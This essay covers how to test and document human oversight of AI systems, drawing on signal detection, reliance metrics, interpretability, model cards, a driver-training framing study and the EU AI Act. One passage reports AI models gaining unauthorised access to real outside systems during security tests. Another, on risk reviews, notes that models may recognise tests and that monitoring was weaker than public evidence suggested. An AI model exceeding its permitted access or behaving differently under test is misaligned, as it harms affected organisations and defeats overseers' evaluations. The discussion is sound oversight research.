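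The false-alarm rate matters because people can catch more failures simply by becoming more suspicious. *d′* measures how well someone tells good outputs from bad ones, separately from their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before objecting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI users mostly report accuracy and agreement with the AI, and so miss shifts in the criterion. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, found a large shift when five language models, in place of human overseers, checked restaurant recommendations. Together the models caught at least 99% of the planted errors in every condition. But as the recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully the work had been done, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct ones to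 rejecting 96%. It would still have scored very well on a test made up only of failures.

A perfect score on a small test can also overstate an operator's ability. A hit rate of 100% gives an infinite *d′*, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of staged failures, which turns 20 out of 20 into 97.6%. The binomial formula that Peh and colleagues use to decide how many trial runs a test question needs also works for operators. Someone who catches all of *n* staged failures could still, at 95% confidence, have a true miss rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This upper limit is 26% after ten catches and falls below 10% only after 29 catches without a miss.

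### Controlling

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that effective oversight requires both detecting errors reliably and intervening effectively. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly asks for oversight to have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. A test of control therefore has to continue after the operator notices a problem, to check whether they can intervene effectively.

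A hospital could replay a shift to a nurse on a training copy of its records, with the usual number of patients and interruptions. During the replay, a patient gets a low sepsis score before his blood count has come back. The testers record when the screen first showed that the count was missing, when the nurse noticed, and what she did next. The time an operator has to respond depends on the danger. It may be an hour for a nurse but only seconds for a driver in a simulator study of reactions.

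Some nurses will never react. If the testers leave them out of the average reaction time, a course could seem to speed people up when more of them are missing the problem. It is safer to report the share who acted in time.

Testers should judge the quality of the intervention separately. Two nurses may both disregard the score, but one examines the patient and follows up with the laboratory while the other moves on to the next bed. A clinician who doesn't know which of them took the course should rate what they did. The testers should also count needless interventions during long stretches when nothing is wrong. Failures should be about as rare as they are on the ward, because it is easy to stay alert when two cases in three are faulty, as they were in the prediction test.

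Some of the staged failures should be of kinds the nurse hasn't been taught. She can't be expected to identify these, but she can notice that a result makes no sense and examine the patient herself instead. An operator with a *d′* of 0.3 on paper might still do reasonably well here, if the failure leaves a trace she can see.

### Explaining

After a staged incident, the operator writes down what the system did, what she did and what she thinks caused the problem. She does this before she sees any logs or talks to the technicians. Testers can then use the logs to establish the facts, such as which inputs the system received, what it returned and when she overrode it.

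Logs usually don't establish what caused a result, so the testers also need controlled reruns, in which they change one thing and keep the rest the same. For example, if the hiring manager blames a low score on poor sound, the technicians can correct the errors in the transcript and run the rating again. A rise to a normal level would support her explanation, while a score that barely changed would show she was wrong, even if her explanation sounded plausible. Some systems, including most chatbots, can give different outputs for the same input, so the technicians should run both versions many times and compare the averages. A rerun shows that an input made a difference, but not how the software used it, which the manager doesn't need to know. She should get full marks for answering "I don't know" when the developers don't know either.

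An operator's explanation and her decision need separate marks. Peh and colleagues propose switching off the AI once a candidate has handed in her work, then asking her what the work says or does. An accurate description counts as correct even if the work is wrong, which separates candidates who made a mistake from those who didn't know what they were submitting. Peh and colleagues cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

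### Measures of appropriate reliance

Studies of AI advice often measure appropriate reliance directly. The participant makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such experiments and found three approaches.

The traditional approach to measuring reliance uses only the final decision. Following wrong advice counts as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. This doesn't show whether someone recognised good advice or already agreed with it. A newer approach uses only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the person's wrong first answers that they corrected after right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of their right first answers that they kept despite wrong advice. The third approach, which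 only two of the studies used, measures whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

Here is an invented set of 100 yes-or-no decisions, with an AI that is again right 85% of the time:

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

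Her RAIR is 15/20, or 75%, and her RSR is 4/10, or 40%. The AI raised her accuracy from 75% to 84%, but she abandoned six of the ten right answers that it contradicted. If she had followed it every time, she would have scored 85%, with a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, so neither rate means much without the other.

Neither figure includes the five cases in which she and the AI were both wrong. A developer's warning could be especially valuable in those cases, because her own judgement gives her no reason to object. A test of whether such warnings work should report those cases separately. The method also assumes that she can decide before the system does, which is possible with a job application but often not with a car that is already steering.

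The review gives good reasons to be careful with these experiments' results. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, who lack the background knowledge that might help a nurse catch an error. In about 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven studies simulated the AI, which lets researchers choose its errors. But those errors may not follow the same patterns as a trained system's, so there may be no real error boundary to learn. Most studies also measured one-off interactions, whereas operators may rely on a system differently after months of use. Raees and Papangelis add that these measures mostly assume a fixed right answer, which a chatbot's output often doesn't have.

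### Language models as test-takers

Since human test-takers are expensive, some researchers use language models instead, a method called automated simulatability. The model reads an explanation of another AI system and predicts that system's outputs, and researchers take the accuracy of its predictions as a measure of how useful the explanation is.

In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues showed in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that the test-taking models can score well without using the explanation. One of the systems they explained sorts short biographies by occupation, and a language model can sort them itself without learning anything about the system. On several datasets, the test-takers scored above 70% when they had seen only a description of the task and the names of the categories. The researchers had balanced the test so that the system was wrong in half the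 cases, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the test-takers must have given the same wrong answer as the system in at least 40% of the cases it got wrong.

Adding explanations changed the test-takers' predictions only slightly, and sometimes the content of the explanations hardly seemed to matter. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to dentistry and teeth, while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor". The average score was 71.2% with both. Telling the test-takers to imitate the system generally made their predictions worse.

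Poché and colleagues found that replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the test-taker has to learn from the explanation, favors explanations that reveal the hidden names. An "explanation" that only revealed which class was "surgeon" beat every other method of its type, though it contained nothing about how the system behaves. The researchers recommend including this kind of explanation as a baseline, using many of the system's errors, and choosing tasks that test-takers can't easily solve alone.

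Their test-takers were small models that did not reason step by step. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also solve the task better without them. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved the stronger of two language-model judges by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one by about 30, because the stronger one already predicted well without help.

Subtracting the score that predictors get without an explanation removes much of this unearned credit. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 60% to 70% counts as 25%. Across 18 models that explained their own answers, they found gains of 11% to 37% on this scale. But all their predictors were language models, and the result may not hold for people. When Hong and Roth gave the same questions to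 people and a language model, the model's yes-or-no predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. A developer can use language models to compare a hundred drafts of a warning overnight, but the hospital still has to test the best one with nurses.

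## Collecting what developers know and marking what they do not

An employer who wants to hold back three of ten known failures for a test first needs a list of all ten, which developers rarely have ready. Their knowledge is scattered across test logs, bug reports, old presentations and their own memories. Someone has to interview them, gather the test results for each condition, list the known failures with their triggers, and record what nobody has tested. That person also has to mark each item as measured, inferred or guessed, because an operator reading the manual can't otherwise tell a test result from an engineer's hunch.

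Suppose a company has trained software to detect pedestrians for a car and wants to tell its safety drivers what to expect from it at night in fog.

### Interviewing the builders

Even developers who want to explain their work fail to pass on much of what they know. For *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team*, Piorkowski, Park and colleagues (2021) interviewed three data scientists and a strategy consultant at IBM over ten sessions, and studied slides and documents the four had made for colleagues. The four worked in a department that builds AI for other IBM teams and then hands it over to them to maintain, so they had good reason to explain it well.

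Knowledge is lost partly because it is spread across teams. People in different roles join and leave a project at different stages, and they don't see much of each other's work. Business experts may explain a problem to a consultant, who then explains it to the data scientists. Piorkowski and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone. At the pedestrian-software company, one engineer might know why the training data contains so little fog but may have changed jobs.

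Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it fully. The IBM developers often had only their experience to go on when judging, before building a model, whether it would meet expectations. An engineer may rightly sense that fog will cause trouble without knowing why. She will usually reveal more if asked about particular incidents than about the system's limitations. An interviewer could ask when the software last surprised her, or which streets she would avoid when showing it to a customer.

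Developers also leave out what seems too obvious to state. One IBM data scientist answered the same questions in two or three meetings before noticing the repetition and putting the answers in a shared document. The consultant took several exchanges to learn that another team wanted the error codes documented. In both cases, the other side knew enough to ask. A safety driver who has never seen the training data won't think to ask whether it included fog, and an engineer who has worked with it for a year may assume everyone knows it contains little fog. It would help if the driver described an ordinary night's work and the engineer interrupted whenever the driver assumed something untrue.

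Facts collected from developers also have to be put in terms their audience can use. The consultant spent two to three days making three slides about precision, the share of a model's alerts that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases it catches. His audience came to understand both terms but still couldn't see what they meant for the business. A driver would have the same trouble with "98% recall" and would get more from hearing that the software misses one pedestrian in 50 and where it tends to miss them.

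Piorkowski and colleagues call their findings preliminary because they interviewed only four people at one company and heard only the developers' side. Most of the interviewees' audiences were managers, engineers and business experts at the same company. A driver or nurse is further removed from the developers than these audiences, and probably misses more of what the developers know.

### From test results to a list of failures

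A single average is of little use to a driver who works mostly at night, so the collector should ask for results by condition. In *MLTEing Models*, Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues propose a procedure, developed by the US Army and Carnegie Mellon University, that could help. Developers and the system's owners first agree on the properties the model must have. The developers then choose a measurement and an acceptable range for each property, such as accuracy above 0.85, and a program combines the results into a report. If "detects pedestrians in night fog" is on the list but has no result, everyone can see the gap. But the procedure can't reveal a condition that nobody listed, so drivers should help write the list, since they know which roads fill with fog in October. Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated the procedure with practitioners.

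Developers need to describe each known failure by a trigger that the operator can recognise. "Confidence falls when contrast is low" may help an engineer, but "it misses people in pale coats in fog" is more useful to a driver. When only the software can detect a trigger, the developers have to find a rough substitute that the driver can see, or build a warning into the car. Algorithms can help find triggers by searching test data for groups of similar errors.

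The length of the list depends on how thoroughly people searched. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Staff had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

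A reader of the July list could not have known that it was missing one entry. A count of known failures means little without a note of where and how its compilers searched. For the pedestrian software, "no reported problems in fog" could mean that drivers often drove in fog without trouble, or that the company never asked them.

### What thirty clean trials show

Testers may have staged 30 pedestrian crossings in night fog without a miss. To see how much that shows, let *p* be the true chance of a miss. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean run less likely still:

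(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The same bound applies to an operator who catches every staged failure in a test. Thirty clean crossings are therefore consistent with a miss rate as high as about 10% (9.5% by the exact formula), and a single miss among the thirty would raise the bound to about 15%. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes around 3,000 clean trials.

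Combining conditions can hide how little testing some of them received. If the company staged 10,000 crossings without a miss, the bound on the overall miss rate is 0.03%. But if only 30 of those crossings took place in night fog, the bound for night fog is still close to 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty crossings by the same actor, in the same coat, on the same evening are closer to one trial than to thirty. Choosing which results to report can also mislead drivers. If software misses one pedestrian in ten in each of 20 conditions, and developers run 30 trials in each, any one condition has only a 4% chance of showing no misses, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 58%. If the developers report only that condition, drivers will trust the software there without good reason.

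Even a properly calculated bound applies only to fog like the fog tested. Trials with a fog machine on a flat track can't show what happens in thick sea fog with oncoming headlights. The developers may have good grounds for expecting similar results, but they are relying on an assumption about fog that more trials on the track won't test.

### Headline scores and consistency

A system can also answer a question correctly and then get it wrong on the next try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and given several tries they could solve every group. When they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and all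 the variants, their average fell to 85.8%.

Other models were far less consistent. In a comparison of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all scored at least 98.5% when one success in several tries was enough, but the least consistent scored only 18.6% under the stricter rule. A successful demonstration shows a buyer that the system can do the task, but gives little evidence that it will do so every time.

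Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail at simple questions in general. The gap between the two ways of scoring is still a reason for developers to run each test input several times and report the spread.

Repeated runs also help developers decide what kind of warning to write. If a model fails on the same picture every time, developers can look for a trigger and tell operators about it. If it fails on one run in ten for no visible reason, operators need a routine check, such as looking at the picture themselves. Some failures are partly predictable. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, so developers could tell operators to check whatever the model reports about images, even though no one can predict which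 image it will misread.

### Measured, inferred or guessed

An item is measured if someone tested it in the stated condition, on the current version, and kept the count. It is inferred if it follows from measurements and a stated assumption. Everything else that a developer believes about the system is a guess. For the imaginary pedestrian software, part of the record might look like this:

| What the developers report | Basis | Label | What the driver can take from it |
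|---|---|---|---|
| No misses in light fog at night | 30 staged crossings | Measured | The miss rate in similar fog could still be near 10% |
| More misses in thick fog | Detection distance shrank as the test fog thickened | Inferred | Take over as the fog thickens |
| Snow is about as bad as fog | One engineer's opinion | Guessed | Don't rely on the software in snow until someone tests it |
| Nothing about people carrying umbrellas | No test and no opinion | Untested | No basis for a prediction |

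Guesses belong in the record because much of what experienced developers know will first appear as guesses. But a guess is easy to mistake for a fact after it has passed through several people. For example, an engineer says that snow is probably about as bad as fog, a consultant leaves out "probably", and a trainer tells drivers that the company has looked into snow. This is less likely to happen if the claim is labeled as a guess and the label stays attached to it.

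Developers can also state how sure they are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger of catastrophic harm from the company's models, grades its claims with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". It also lists four ways its assessment of misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, in which case some of the results might not describe how the models behave in ordinary use.

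A developer's confidence in a claim and the evidence for it need separate entries, because an engineer can be very sure of a guess and have a lot of doubt about a measurement from 30 trials.

### Looking inside the system

Inspecting a model can reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for, if the model is simple enough to read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) describes a case from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of the readable models had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients in the data really had done better, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it on patients, partly because it might have learned similar things that they couldn't see. Developers who find such a rule can tell clinicians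 not to send a pneumonia patient with asthma home just because the model gives a low risk score.

Large language models are harder to interpret. Tracing methods like Anthropic's can help developers investigate a particular failure or identify a possible trigger. They can't yet list everything a model will get wrong, and finding nothing suspicious in the traced parts is weak evidence about the rest.

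Interpretability research is useful to an operator mainly after the developers have turned a finding into a prediction and tested it. If a trace suggests that the pedestrian software relies on seeing legs, the developers can test it by staging crossings by people in long coats. Until they do, they should label the warning "it may miss people in long coats" as an inference.

### An outside check on a developer's evidence

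Anthropic's report argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing.

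When reviewers agree that the risk is low, their reason affects how long that conclusion will hold. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable successor needs a new assessment. A conclusion based on good safeguards might still hold for the successor, since the safeguards might protect against it too. Someone who hears only that the risk is low can't tell which reason applies.

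A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had made a related suggestion, that Anthropic identify which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they proved wrong. For each major claim, METR also rated separately the adequacy of the evidence, the rigour of the reasoning and whether it agreed with the claim. It agreed with several claims but criticised the arguments for them. The same format would suit more ordinary systems. For example, a hospital might agree that a sepsis model is safe to use at night but reject the vendor's reason for thinking so.

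A reviewer can also agree with a developer about the overall risk but disagree about whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

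The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the problem is common to the industry. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra is writing about rare catastrophes, which are much harder to measure than missed pedestrians. A driver's employer can stage more crossings in fog, but it must also ask whether the developer's tests could have revealed a problem if there was one.

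### Knowledge that developers withhold

Some gaps in a record are deliberate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions in the 2025 review were meant to protect commercially sensitive information and avoid helping people misuse the models, and METR considered them justified on balance.

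Withholding can make the remaining evidence misleading as well as incomplete. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The 2025 report reduced this harm by marking each redaction where it occurred, so readers could tell that something was missing. Anthropic also added some details about differences between its models after METR asked for a summary of what it had removed. Zhou and Danks pointed out that users seldom need the secret itself, and a record for operators can likewise mark an item as "withheld" so that nobody takes it for untested.

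Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, withheld knowledge of a learned system from the workers who operate it. Since 2016, call screeners on the county's child welfare hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A screener hears a report of possible abuse or neglect, looks up the family's records and recommends whether the county should investigate. The tool uses administrative records, such as the family's past contact with child welfare services and the courts, to estimate how likely the county is to remove a child from the home within two years. It gives the screener this estimate as a score from 1 to 20. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports by default, though a supervisor can override this.

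For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched screeners at work and interviewed them and their supervisors. The workers knew broadly what the score was for, but had received little training on it. The county had not told them which factors the model used or how much each counted, out of concern that they might manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The county owns the tool and has published technical reports about it, so commercial secrecy was not the reason.

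The screeners tried to work out the rest for themselves. They guessed a family's score before looking at it, almost as a game, and discussed surprising results with one another. Many came to believe that large families and families with a long history of county services got higher scores, even when the new allegation was minor. They also saw a mismatch between the tool's purpose, which was to predict years ahead, and their own, which was to decide whether a child was safe now.

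Guessing scores is good practice at predicting the tool's output, but a screener could become very good at it without learning when the score is wrong. The score appears within seconds, while the outcome it predicts may take two years.

Even so, screeners caught some errors. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display incorrect scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners had other information about the family, from the call and the records, so they could notice that a score made little sense without knowing how the model worked.

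Their judgement also changed who was investigated. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of decisions with what the algorithm alone would have recommended. The workers' decisions produced a gap of 9 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, compared with 20 under the algorithm alone. The effect on accuracy was less clear. Neither study compared these screeners with others who had the knowledge they lacked, so the studies don't show how much better they might have done with it.

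The county's worry that screeners would manipulate the score was reasonable for information they enter themselves, such as who belongs to the household. It is a weaker reason for secrecy about old records they can't change, and no reason to hide the model's blind spots. For example, a family that pays privately for drug treatment may leave fewer traces in county records than one that uses public services, so its low score may partly reflect missing data. A screener could use a warning about this without knowing any factor's weight, and the warning wouldn't help her manipulate the score.

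## Writing the knowledge down for operators

If Allegheny County decided to warn its screeners that missing records can lower a family's score, it would have to choose where to put the warning. The county already publishes technical reports on the tool, but a screener with a caller on the line won't open one. A developer's full record of measurements, inferences and guesses is also too long for an operator to use at work, so someone has to select from it for each kind of reader.

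### Documents for different readers

The best-known format for describing a trained model is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). This short document covers the model's intended uses, its data, and its performance for different groups and conditions. Its readers include other developers, buyers and policymakers. Companies that make large language models also publish system cards, which describe a model together with its safeguards and can run to more than a hundred pages. These are useful to researchers and to businesses that build on the model, but hardly anyone reads one before using a chatbot.

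In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (2020), Sendak, Gao and colleagues summarized a sepsis model for clinicians on one page. The page is laid out like a product label, with sections on how the model works, how well it performed, how to use it and when not to. The paper presents this design but doesn't test whether clinicians who read the label make better decisions.

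Instructions for use are longer and mainly serve the organisation that installs the system, while a quick-start guide is for someone about to use it for the first time. The same fact needs different treatment in each document. Epic's advice to disregard early sepsis scores when no blood count has come back might appear like this:

| Document | Main reader | What it might contain about missing blood counts |
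|---|---|---|
| Model card | Hospital analysts and other developers | How much scores vary with and without the count, and the number of patients tested |
| Instructions for use | The hospital | The limitation, how to work out the share of local patients it affects, and how to add a warning to the screen |
| Model facts label | Doctors and nurses | A warning to disregard the score until the count is back |
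| Quick-start guide | A nurse on her first shift | A picture of the screen with the count missing, and what to do next |

The nurse can act on the label without the statistics, but an analyst who wants to check the warning needs them. Each short document should therefore cite the part of the longer one that contains the evidence. The hospital also needs one person to keep all four documents consistent, or the label may still carry last year's advice after the instructions have changed.

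### From a vague limitation to a usable entry

Developers often describe limitations in phrases such as "performance may be reduced when data are incomplete". That is true of almost any system, and it doesn't tell a nurse what to look for or what to do. A usable entry gives the condition, a way to recognise it, the system's behaviour and the operator's response. For the missing blood count, with invented details of the hospital's screen, it could read:

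| Part of the entry | Text for the nurse |
|---|---|
| Condition | The patient arrived less than an hour ago and has no complete blood count |
| How to recognise it | The results tab lists the count as "pending" or doesn't list it |
| What the system does | It shows an ordinary-looking score that may change a lot when the count arrives |
| What to do | Disregard the score, whether high or low. Assess the patient as you would without it, and look again when the count is back |
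| Basis | Measured by Epic |

Unlike the vague sentence, the entry requires the writer to consider whether the nurse should trust the score of a patient who has waited two hours and still has no count. Epic's advice covers only the first hour, so the writer has to ask the developers. If they don't know, the writer should note that in the entry.

Recognition is usually the hardest part to write, because developers find conditions in data and operators have to spot them at work. The response can also be harder to write than it looks, because it has to be an action the operator can take. "Use caution" doesn't specify an action, and a nurse can follow "assess the patient yourself" only if there is time.

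A writer can't give every known failure this much space. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) suggest keeping descriptions actionable, simple, and limited to common or serious failures. They also ran one of the few experiments on whether such descriptions help.

### Do short descriptions of failures help?

Cabrera and colleagues had 225 online crowd workers classify 30 items each. Some judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, some sorted satellite images into ten types of scene, and some identified birds from ten species. In each task, a third of the workers worked alone, and the rest saw an AI's answer. Half of those who saw the answer also saw a description of the AI's weakness whenever an item belonged to a group the AI handled badly. A typical description was that the AI confuses two particular classes 80% of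 the time.

The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak group and one of five in the other. In the review task, the weak groups were reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were a pair of similar wrens and a pair of similar woodpeckers. In the satellite image task, the AI mixed up clouds with glaciers and meadows with golf courses.

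People with the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone on two of the tasks, by about 14 percentage points for reviews and 8 for birds, though the bird result only just reached statistical significance. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw the AI's answers without the descriptions, and this comparison matters most to a developer deciding whether to write them. For satellite images, overall accuracy did not differ. People working alone were already right about 90% of the time, so they could spot the AI's mistakes without being told.

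Among the six weak groups, people with descriptions did significantly better than people with the AI alone only on the woodpeckers. People working without the AI could also tell the woodpeckers apart, so the description mostly stopped the AI from misleading people. Cabrera and colleagues think descriptions also led people to rely more on the AI for ordinary items. This is plausible, since someone who knows where the errors are has less reason to doubt everything else, but the difference from seeing the AI alone was again not statistically significant.

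The reviews show how a description can be accurate and still fail to help. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time on some group, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer in both weak groups and accepted it elsewhere would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. Accepting every answer would have given 73%, and the people with descriptions averaged less than that. They knew that the AI was unreliable on these reviews, but the description left them to work out what to do about it. "If the review has more than three exclamation marks, choose the opposite of the AI's answer" might have served them better. (A real developer who knew this would change the software, but many failures have no such easy fix.)

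The experiment also showed the description on screen beside each affected item. Someone who has read the same warning in a manual must remember it and notice when it applies, so a manual will probably help less. On the other hand, the crowd workers had no training in these tasks, and a person who can't tell a real review from a fake one has little else to rely on. A nurse who learns that a score is unreliable can assess the patient in other ways.

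Descriptions did not significantly change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. This should somewhat reassure developers who worry that admitting failures will put users off.

### The same facts under two names

Readers also respond to how a document presents its facts. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, paid for an experiment that kept the facts about a driving system the same but changed its name and the emphasis. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) taught 90 drivers to use the same Cadillac, with its logos covered. Its Super Cruise system could steer, accelerate and brake on mapped motorways, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over without notice. None of the 90 had driven a car with this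 type of system.

Half of the drivers learned about "DriveAssist", in materials that stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive", in materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. Within each half, a third read a glossy guide, a third watched a video and a third rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system. A photograph for DriveAssist showed a driver with her hands on her lap, near the wheel, while one for AutonoDrive showed her smiling with her hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly in a flat voice. Neither version left out important safety information or included anything false.

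Afterwards, 88 of the 90 correctly answered that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to keep paying attention. The name and emphasis made more difference to what they thought the car could do. The researchers described eight possible collisions, such as a deer walking towards the lane, and asked whether the car would avoid them by itself. In all eight cases, AutonoDrive drivers were more confident that it would, although the system probably couldn't have avoided most of the collisions by itself. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using it.

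Some of them believed things that directly contradicted their training. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety stresses in its summary of the study that every version of the training explained that the system responded only to vehicles in front. After the training and a drive, 84% of the DriveAssist drivers knew that the system couldn't detect vehicles beside the car, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive drivers.

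The drivers then took the car about 31 miles along a quiet motorway in Maryland, with a researcher in the passenger seat. In video samples, AutonoDrive drivers had both hands away from the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for DriveAssist drivers. Their feet were away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 54% for DriveAssist drivers.

Near the end of the road, the system handed back control without advance notice. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% of drivers took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6% in the DriveAssist group. But at four seconds, the limit the researchers had chosen for an acceptable response, the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. The researcher in the car also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened some of the longest delays. The name's effect on reaction time is therefore uncertain, though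 there is much better evidence that it affected beliefs and hand position.

The demonstration had a clearer effect on reactions. Drivers who had watched a researcher use the system were the least likely to take over within four seconds, yet they found the training more useful than drivers who had watched the video did, at least for learning how to switch the system on. Seeing the system work well for several miles may have reassured them more than the warnings worried them.

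Driving the car did not correct the false beliefs. Among DriveAssist drivers, the share who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve if its speed was set too high rose from 27% before the drive to 62% after it. Nothing on the quiet road tested that belief. Singer and Jenness cite earlier work on adaptive cruise control in which drivers gradually forgot limitations they never encountered. Uneventful trips can therefore weaken the effect of a written warning about a rare failure.

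AutonoDrive drivers were more confident whether or not confidence was justified. In signal detection terms, the materials seem to have shifted the drivers' criterion more than they improved their ability to tell safe situations from dangerous ones. Stressing limitations makes people more careful in general, but developers still have to teach them the specific situations where the system fails.

Stressing the limits didn't discourage people from using the system. Drivers in every group kept it on for 92% to 93% of the route, and the two names made no difference to how well they thought it performed. Developers may therefore lose very little by choosing the more cautious wording. Changing the name alone might not be enough, since the photographs, tone and wording also changed and the experiment can't separate their effects. Of the AutonoDrive drivers, 42% thought the name made the system sound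 more capable than it was, but the group still overestimated it.

The study does not establish how much of Super Cruise came from training on data. That matters little here, because the study varied the information people received about a system whose limits its makers already knew. Enthusiastic materials could do more harm for a learned system with unknown limits, since readers would have no specific warnings to balance them.

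Writers can easily check a draft by giving it to a few people who have never used the system, then asking them about the things the draft says the system can't do. If half of them think the car can detect objects to its side, the draft has failed, even if it correctly says the car can't.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of this writing for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software. The Act divides the work between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

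*Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, providers must also report performance for specific groups of people and describe the data the system needs. The instructions also cover maintenance, logs and arrangements for human oversight.

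Article 14, which covers oversight itself, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a good deal to interpretation. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system. A deployer that has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed must inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend its use.

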